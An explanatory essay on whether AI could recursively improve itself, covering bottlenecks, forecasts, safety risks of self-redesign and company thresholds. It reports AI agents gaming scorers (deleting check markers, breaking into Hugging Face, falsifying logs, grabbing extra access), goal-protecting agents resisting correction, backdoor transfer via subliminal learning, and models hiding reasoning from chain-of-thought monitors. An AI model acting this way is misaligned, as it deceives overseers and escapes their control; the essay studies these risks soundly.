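Most of the computing power that AI companies use for research goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. If a company automated its researchers without buying more chips, far more researchers would be competing for the same machines.

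How much limited computing power would slow self-improvement depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing power to try to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size, computing power is a much smaller obstacle.

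Researchers already use small models to predict how some properties of large ones will change, and AI might improve those predictions. But an idea that works in a small model can still fail in a large one, as happened in the architecture searches. According to other research, new algorithms have improved training efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest. This suggests that some of the best ideas help only with very large amounts of computing power, so they would help less if companies stopped adding chips. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, developers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might look for and find different ideas.

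Companies could help settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

The supply of chips isn't fixed in practice, and total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI can also earn revenue that pays for more chips. In the third case in the table, steadily adding chips would prevent the slowdown, but growth would eventually settle at a rate set by the chip supply instead of accelerating without limit. Power, money and public opposition all limit that supply. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

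### How quickly can the loop turn?

Even with plenty of chips, a training run takes time. Chan and colleagues note that the largest can last three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until its training is finished. If every generation took three months to train, companies could produce only four generations a year, however clever the AI researchers were.

Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that developers may be able to get around the delay caused by long training runs. They can keep improving a model after its main training run, for example with further training or better tools. More efficient algorithms can also shorten the run. Nobody knows how far either approach can go, and companies may prefer to use more efficient algorithms to train a larger model rather than to finish sooner.

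The time each generation takes also affects what kind of growth is possible. In the accelerating case in the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into slightly less than eight years. This happens because, in the equation, better software improves research instantly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time per trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero.

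A fixed generation time doesn't rule out acceleration, though. Suppose each generation takes three months, but the first doubles the level of software, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by eight. The level would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite on every date. Ord considers such growth an important possibility that earlier work neglected. It could be much too fast for companies and governments to keep up with, so a minimum training time is only partly reassuring.

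### What if there is too little data?

AI models have learned mainly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may also find it hard to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly replaced human data with problems that software can check. This approach suits AI research reasonably well, since software can also score many changes to a training program. It suits biology less well because laboratory experiments are slow, expensive and noisy.

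Data may matter even more than the usual estimates suggest, because some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms come from better data. Filtering bad text out of a dataset, for example, gives a large gain once and much smaller gains after that. Practice tasks with automatic checks are easier to keep producing, and AI could help write them. A shortage of data is therefore most likely to hold back areas where nobody knows how to build a good check.

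### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

Research tasks that no program can score could also slow self-improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The analogy suits an agent that quickly finds the easy improvements but leaves the harder ones to people. A sudden run of improvements might then mean only that the agent has started on a new algorithm that still has easy improvements left.

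Some parts of the work also have natural limits. If a training routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it can easily find, and is then limited by the parts AI can't improve.

The loop might also accelerate without making AI much better at everything else, because it requires only the abilities that help improve AI, such as writing faster code or choosing better training settings. An AI system could get much better at these and at mathematics while improving only slowly at work with no clear right answer. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one.

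The main reply is that narrow progress could spread. An AI system that can only optimise what it can measure might still find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with tasks that are hard to score. Chan and colleagues also cite a mathematical study in which AI gradually takes over research on both software and hardware. In that study, an explosion is possible in principle even while humans still do some tasks, provided automation advances fast enough. But nobody has the data to say which tasks will remain hard to automate, or for how long.

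### Four possible patterns of growth

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describes several ways progress could continue after AI reaches human-level ability. It starts from the growth of "effective compute", which combines three trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms need only a third as much computing power to do the same thing. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

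If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, progress is linear, with an equal step each year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Recursive self-improvement could make it hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as the system improves. The accelerating case in the table follows this pattern, which in theory reaches infinity at a finite date.

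Real processes run into limits long before that. The fourth pattern is therefore an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-shaped curve can look much like exponential or hyperbolic growth, so a year or two of acceleration would not show forecasters where the curve will flatten. It could flatten before AI overtakes the best human researchers or long afterwards.

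AI could also have very large effects without an explosion. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent improvements in chips and algorithms continue. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years, even if the best AI systems never became more capable.

### What the forecasts depend on

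Some people shortened their forecasts after METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, subtitled its update that month "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

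Other forecasts came before METR's report. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the typical superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%.

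| Forecast | What it says | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 | AI takes over the remaining research work within about a year, and r stays above 1 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement possibly within a year | The recent speed-up continues without a new bottleneck |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | On some tentative extrapolations, AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028 | Progress on measured tasks carries over to real projects |
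| Jack Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance of an AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028 | AI learns to do the parts of research that still need people |
| Naam, September 2026 | No sudden explosion soon | The loop stays several times too weak to sustain itself |
| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | 20% and 8% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 | Limits on chips and research hold back most of the possible speed-up |

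These forecasts describe different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Clark's is about whether AI could build a successor without people, while Naam's is about whether each successor would then improve the next by enough to keep progress accelerating. Both could be right if AI fully automated its own development in 2028 but the gains shrank with every generation. The 2025 survey is harder to compare with the rest because its respondents had not seen the next year's progress, and some of them would probably give higher figures now.

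## Why might self-redesign make an AI system harder to keep safe?

Each round of self-redesign replaces a tested system with an untested one, whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. The new version's goals could differ from the old one's, or it could inherit a flaw that nobody noticed. It could have been selected because it exploited a fault in the scoring. Its architecture could make its reasoning harder to read, and the next version could arrive before anyone has finished testing this one.

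The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Researchers have observed AI systems exploiting faulty scorers and have shown in experiments that one model can pick up a hidden trait from another model's output. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but that is not evidence that an AI-designed architecture would have the same effect. The claims that goals would change over many generations and that testing would fall dangerously far behind are inferences from theory and present trends.

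### Would a system protect its own goals?

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would try to protect its goals from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. Suppose the coding assistant's goal is to write software without security holes, and it could switch to a version whose only goal is speed. The new version would write less secure software, so an assistant that chooses its actions by its present goal would refuse to switch.

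Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent can use any action to replace its own decision rule or its utility function, u, which scores each step from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected total:

value = E[u(step 1) + γ·u(step 2) + γ²·u(step 3) + …]

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The agent's actions depend on which goal it uses to score the future and whose behaviour it expects.

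| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects future actions from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Its present or its modified self | Gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | Sees no difference between modifying itself and not, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its modified self | Makes only harmless modifications |

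One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a perfect score at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose that, by the original utility function, playing properly would earn 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. After the change the agent would have no reason to win, and would earn only 0.1 a step by that same function, or 1 in total. The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 6 and enters the command, while the realistic agent compares 1 with 6 and keeps playing chess.

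Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible decision rule, every rule it later adopts will serve the original goal equally well. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues didn't need this assumption.

To reliably preserve its goals through a redesign, an agent needs to know exactly what each modification will do, and today's systems don't. One of the smaller versions of Qwen3.5, for example, submitted an edit to its own weights that ruined its accuracy. That edit damaged its abilities and not its goals, but a system that can't foresee damage to its abilities probably can't foresee damage to its goals either. It also isn't clear that language models have anything as definite as a utility function. If their goals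 are spread across habits learned in training, a redesign could change those goals without the system ever having considered the change.

A system that did protect its goals would create the opposite problem. If its designers had specified the goal badly and wanted to correct it, a realistic agent would resist, because the correction would be a loss when judged by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want would likewise have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Goal preservation is therefore only reassuring if people get the first version of the goal right. The best evidence for Omohundro's drive so far is this kind of reasoning about idealised agents, from which we can infer little about how strong the drive would be in a trained neural network.

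### Why proof is not enough to trust a successor

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that arises when a system relies on proof to approve its successor. They studied "tiling" agents, whose important properties repeat from one version to the next like tiles across a floor.

Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can't check all of B's future actions in advance, because B is supposed to solve problems that A hasn't solved. A knows only that whenever B acts, T proves the action safe. To approve B, it therefore has to prove the following for every statement P of the form "this action is safe":

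if T proves P, then P is true

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. By this theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If A could prove the general statement from T, then T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and requiring a proof would no longer filter out any actions.

An AI system A could approve a successor B if B reasoned from weaker axioms, since a strong formal system can prove that some weaker ones are sound. But B would then have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, and each generation could prove less than the last. The mathematician Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an agent has the same difficulty with its present reasoning, which it can't confirm is sound either.

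Logicians have found some ways around this obstacle. Weaver describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle and shows that several standard ones do not.

A more practical reply is that real AI systems don't work by proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor without claiming to have proved anything. Hibbard similarly argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning, not logic, and that any proof about the outside world is no more reliable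 than a statistical estimate because it rests on assumed probabilities.

This reply removes the logical obstacle but doesn't give the agent a good reason to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues sketch two results in which an agent has no incentive to modify itself. In one, the agent chooses its actions for every possible situation at once, so no version has to trust another. The other assumes that the agent's separate decisions will fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Löb's theorem is therefore better read as a limit on what proof can guarantee than as a prediction of how AI systems will fail. Without proof, some doubt remains each time one version approves the next.

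### How small risks add up

If a safety property survives each redesign with probability p, and the redesigns are independent, it survives n generations with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 50:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If each redesign has a 1% chance of losing a safety property, the chance of losing it within 50 generations is about 39%. To keep the total risk at 1%, each redesign would have to preserve the property with a probability of about 0.9998. Showing by testing that a method is that reliable would be very hard, because a failure rate of one in 5,000 would usually produce no failures in a few hundred trials.

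Agent code changes much faster than new models can be trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds of edits in about two weeks, although not every round built on the one before. Fifty generations of models would take more than 12 years if each needed three months of training.

The 61% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 1% is instead the chance that the method for preserving the property doesn't work at all, then a method that works once will work every time, and the chance of the property surviving 50 generations is still 99%. The true figure could also be lower than 61% if later redesigns are more drastic than early ones, or if one small loss makes the next more likely.

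Developers can also interrupt the process by testing each new generation. If the tests catch nine out of ten losses and the developers go back to the previous version each time, the risk per generation falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the property has about a 95% chance of surviving 50 generations. Careful testing could therefore remove most of the compounding risk, as long as the tests can detect the flaws that matter.

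### Can a model pass on its flaws?

Some flaws can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
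2. Software discards any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4%.

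The numbers can carry a preference because the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those changes by adjusting its weights in a similar direction, which also affects how it talks about animals. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical analysis supports this explanation for models that start from the same weights. In their experiments, the trait didn't pass between models with different starting weights.

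The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model had learned to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student based on the same model became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated everyday requests, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the skill, stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, also passed from teacher to student in the study.

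A shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but may not be necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data and architecture of small models, most of them with 160 million parameters. Among students that showed a clear effect, the median shift toward the teacher's preference was 35.3 percentage points when student and teacher shared a base model. It was 0.8 points when the student started from different weights and saw its original training data in a different order.

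Filtering the data more carefully may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. In three versions of one small model, these artificial lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. If the signal lies in the overall frequencies, a filter that checks examples one at a time won't detect it. Testing the student for the teacher's known flaw may also miss a problem, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

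Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. It appeared when they trained a small set of additional weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the test resembling the training. When they tested a student model that favoured wolves without the standard opening instruction used in its training, its mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. But Tang and colleagues did find subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model, so how easily it arises is still disputed.

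Developers often train new models on text from older ones, and a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights would meet the condition for strong transfer. SEAL, which trains a model on material that the same model wrote, meets it by design. A successor with a new architecture would have to start from different weights, which would probably weaken the transfer. The old model could still pass on flaws in more ordinary ways, for example by choosing biased training data or writing tests that share its blind spots. Tang and colleagues also cite other researchers who passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering it. These experiments show that hidden inheritance is possible over one generation, but not that a dangerous trait would persist through a long series of redesigns.

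### When the search exploits the scorer

A scorer only ever measures a stand-in for what its designers want. The score of a proposed change can be written as:

measured gain = real gain + error in the scorer

A search that keeps the highest-scoring changes will favour those whose scores are inflated by large errors as well as those that bring large real gains. Some of these errors are luck, as with the architectures whose lead shrank on new questions, and will show up in a fresh test. A systematic fault in the test is more dangerous, because a change that exploits it will score well every time developers repeat the test.

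The more changes a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a fault in the scoring. If each proposed change has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, a search that tries 100 changes has about a 10% chance of finding at least one exploit, and a search that tries 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Exploits can also raise the score far more than real improvements do. A better way of editing files might raise a coding agent's score by two points, while a way of making every test report success would raise it to 100%. A more capable AI proposing the changes might find such faults sooner, even if it were only trying to raise the score.

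This problem predates language models. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that had drifted in unproductive directions. The program couldn't reliably identify which of its changes were good. Systems that replace the user with an automatic scorer can run far more rounds, but they lose the user's corrections.

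Researchers have also seen modern systems exploit their scorers. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that its check relied on. In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that some of the tasks had accidentally been impossible to solve legitimately. About 1,200 agents shared ideas for cheating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They expected an automatic evaluator to read their logs, and some falsified records of their actions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

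Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, said that the agents also did many things only because they might be useful later, such as getting better internet access. This resembles another drive Omohundro predicted, to acquire resources. The agents weren't redesigning themselves, so the case doesn't show what self-redesign would do. But if a search had used that test to choose the next version of an agent, it could have selected for the ability to cheat.

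The usual remedy is to improve the scorer. Developers can hide its code, keep it out of the agent's reach, add held-out tests and have people read the changes that produce the biggest gains. These measures help, as they did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. But reading the changes becomes harder when there are thousands of them, and a held-out test helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw as the scorer. Reviewers would also be less likely to notice an exploit that produces a modest gain than one that produces a perfect score.

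### Designs that reason without words

Today's reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading these steps is one way to catch cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, reports that misbehaving models often state their intentions there, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second AI system can read the chain of thought and alert a person or block the action.

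The notes are useful partly because a Transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, from the first to the last. A network with 60 layers can perform roughly 60 steps in a row before it has to produce a piece of text. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language.

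Another architecture could remove this constraint by feeding the network's hidden state directly back into its earlier layers. The model could then reason for many steps without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Developers have a reason to want designs like this, because choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys only about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

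An automated search might adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning unreadable without anyone deciding to give up readability. ASI-ARCH's fitness score, for example, did not include readability, so it would not have penalized such a design. This danger is an inference, since the published searches were designed to find more efficient attention mechanisms, not hidden reasoning.

A model's reasoning can also become less readable without any change to its architecture. Korbak and colleagues list several possible causes. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning clear, and earlier language models drifted away from ordinary English under such training. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Even rewards for the final answer could affect the reasoning, because the same weights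 produce both. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. The concern is therefore not only theoretical, but a decline in one model is not evidence about what self-redesign would do.

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is useful alongside other safeguards even if it catches only some misbehaviour, though the less reliable the chain of thought is, the less its loss would matter. Korbak and colleagues accept that it gives an incomplete picture, that a model could do its harmful reasoning internally while writing harmless text, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. A model that knows people are watching might also learn to hide its intentions. These are good reasons not to treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to give it up.

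If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read, developers could try to compensate. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate internal reasoning into text, though people would then need to check the translation. Korbak and colleagues mention hybrid designs that do part of their reasoning internally and part in writing. Tools that inspect hidden states directly may also improve. This approach can work for a narrow fault, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it repaired a small model that repeated itself endlessly. The repair depended on finding the pattern behind the repetition.

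A search for new architectures could also score candidates on how readable their reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of "legibility", or how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and "coverage", or how much of the necessary reasoning is included. These measures seem useful for rejecting unreadable architectures, but a search that optimises for them may find designs that produce clear and complete explanations while their answers don't depend on those explanations. The measures would probably be more trustworthy as a final check whose results are kept out of the search.

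### Less time for testing

A faster pace makes all of these problems harder to catch. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the concern as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula can't predict when a system will become unsafe. The gap may already be too large even if it isn't growing, or it may widen and still leave enough of a safety margin.

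Suppose a thorough safety test takes eight weeks and a new model arrives every 24 weeks. The developers have 16 weeks to fix any problems before the next model. If development becomes four times as fast and testing doesn't change, a new model arrives every six weeks. Each model is then finished before the tests on the previous one are complete, and the model still being tested may have helped build its successor.

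Some tests can run faster on more computers, but others have to wait for people to examine the results, or for problems that appear only after months of use. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, was still under way when at least one of the models it covered finished training. Anthropic has also found that human review of code is a bottleneck. The concern that a dangerous model might go unnoticed because testing is too slow is an inference about much faster development, and neither example shows that this has happened.

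A company can also wait for the tests to finish before it uses a model to build the next one. Self-improvement can then go only as fast as testing, and the danger comes from the pressure to skip or shorten the tests.

### Can AI speed up safety research too?

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI can also do safety research. If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability work, each new model would arrive in half the time but receive as much safety research as before. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem. In August 2026, the company reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated all ten target failures.

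The August result suggests that AI can fix safety problems once someone has identified them, which is a valuable part of safety work. When the automated researchers can measure a problem, they can try many remedies and keep those that work. AI also speeds up capability research most on tasks of this kind. Finding a failure that nobody has thought of is harder, because the researchers have no score that would show they had missed it. And because they choose fixes by how well they score on a measure of each failure, a fix might hide the symptom without removing its cause.

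Safety research may speed up less than capability research if more of it requires human judgement. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI makes 80% of capability work ten times faster but only 50% of safety work. By Amdahl's law, capability research would then run about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.8 times as fast, so each new model would get roughly half as much safety research as before. A company could make up the difference by assigning twice as many people and agents to safety.

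People also need to know whether they can trust the AI that does this work. If a model has a hidden flaw, another copy of it may overlook the same flaw in a successor, or pass it on through training data it writes. Using a checker from a different model family should reduce this risk, since hidden traits pass much less easily between models built on different base models. But it wouldn't remove blind spots that both families had learned from similar human data.

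Developers could test automated researchers on the harder task by planting flaws in a model and counting how many they find without being told what to look for. Fan and colleagues' repair experiment, in which Qwen3.5 found the damage in a copy of itself, was a small version of this test. But that damage was easy to spot, and a subtle change in a model's goals would be much harder to find.

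## What do companies and governments do when AI starts to build AI?

The main safeguards against AI research outrunning safety work are policies that AI companies write for themselves. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI R&D. In November 2026, OpenAI released a model it rates above one of its thresholds, and Anthropic had just told investors it might be about to reach its own. The law mostly requires companies to publish and follow such policies, and lets the companies choose the thresholds.

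### Where three companies draw the line

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three "tracked" categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Each category has two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully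 automated AI R&D. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for the pace of progress and another for what AI can do alone.

| Company | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI helps the company make two years of progress in one | Stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of all internal AI development |
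| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI can do all AI R&D | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with still tighter security |

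A threshold based on pace is hard to dispute once a company has clearly passed it, but the company finds out late, because faster progress shows up only after months of using the model. A threshold based on ability can give an earlier warning because the company can test a new model before using it, though the warning's reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

The timing of a threshold also matters more for AI R&D than for other risks. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, a company can withhold it from the public. But a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, so a safeguard required only before release could come after the model has helped build its successor.

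### Two risk reports and two reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. In its February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not contain enough evidence to support it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers an updated version of the text, and METR published its review of the original alongside it.

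Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI R&D before fully automating it. A company that watches only for full automation could miss a dangerous acceleration that happens while people still do part of the work.

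METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do R&D in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields in the months since its release. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but less so about how Anthropic reached its conclusion. If a company used a more capable model only internally, there would be no public experience to make up for a weak argument.

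In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests could no longer distinguish between the strongest models, according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company didn't yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

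METR read both this report and a confidential version, and concluded in November that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could find this out only because Anthropic had invited it in. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help govern the company, can also request an outside review of the risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Trust hadn't done so when the August report came out.

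### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In early November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share offering to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional quotes the passage. A few days later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already met the definition, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

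One possible reason for the disagreement is that "twice as fast" can mean twice Anthropic's earlier pace or twice what its pace would be without AI. METR's estimate for the first is 1.9, close enough to two that the threshold could well have been crossed. In August, however, Anthropic used the second, for which METR's central figures imply a factor of only about 1.7, or slightly more.

Measurement can't show whether the threshold has been crossed either, because a threshold of two falls well inside METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3. A company that waited for clear proof would probably act too late. Acting on the first plausible sign might mean tightening security a few months early, which is a much less serious mistake. Neither stronger security nor closer monitoring would require Anthropic to slow its research, so it would lose little by treating the threshold as crossed.

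The prospectus is useful evidence because US law makes companies liable for misleading investors. But the same law encourages them to list every risk, however remote. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the first public version, quotes a more general warning that AI-driven research may make models advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A lawyer might have added that sentence as a precaution. The later statement is harder to dismiss because in it the company says it could soon reach a specific threshold.

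### OpenAI's first "High" rating

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI self-improvement. Just over four months later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two models, Astra and Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card's finding that only Astra meets the High threshold. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model that it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

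OpenAI used five tests. The first two make up an initial stage:

- finding out why real OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs
- writing a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving an already trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power
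- building a model that makes predictions from competition data

thezvi describes the improvement on the third test as a huge jump. He doesn't think the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. That experience is important because the 2025 definition of High is about how much a model helps researchers, and none of these tests measures that directly. All five also set the problem in advance, so they don't show whether the model could choose a good research direction.

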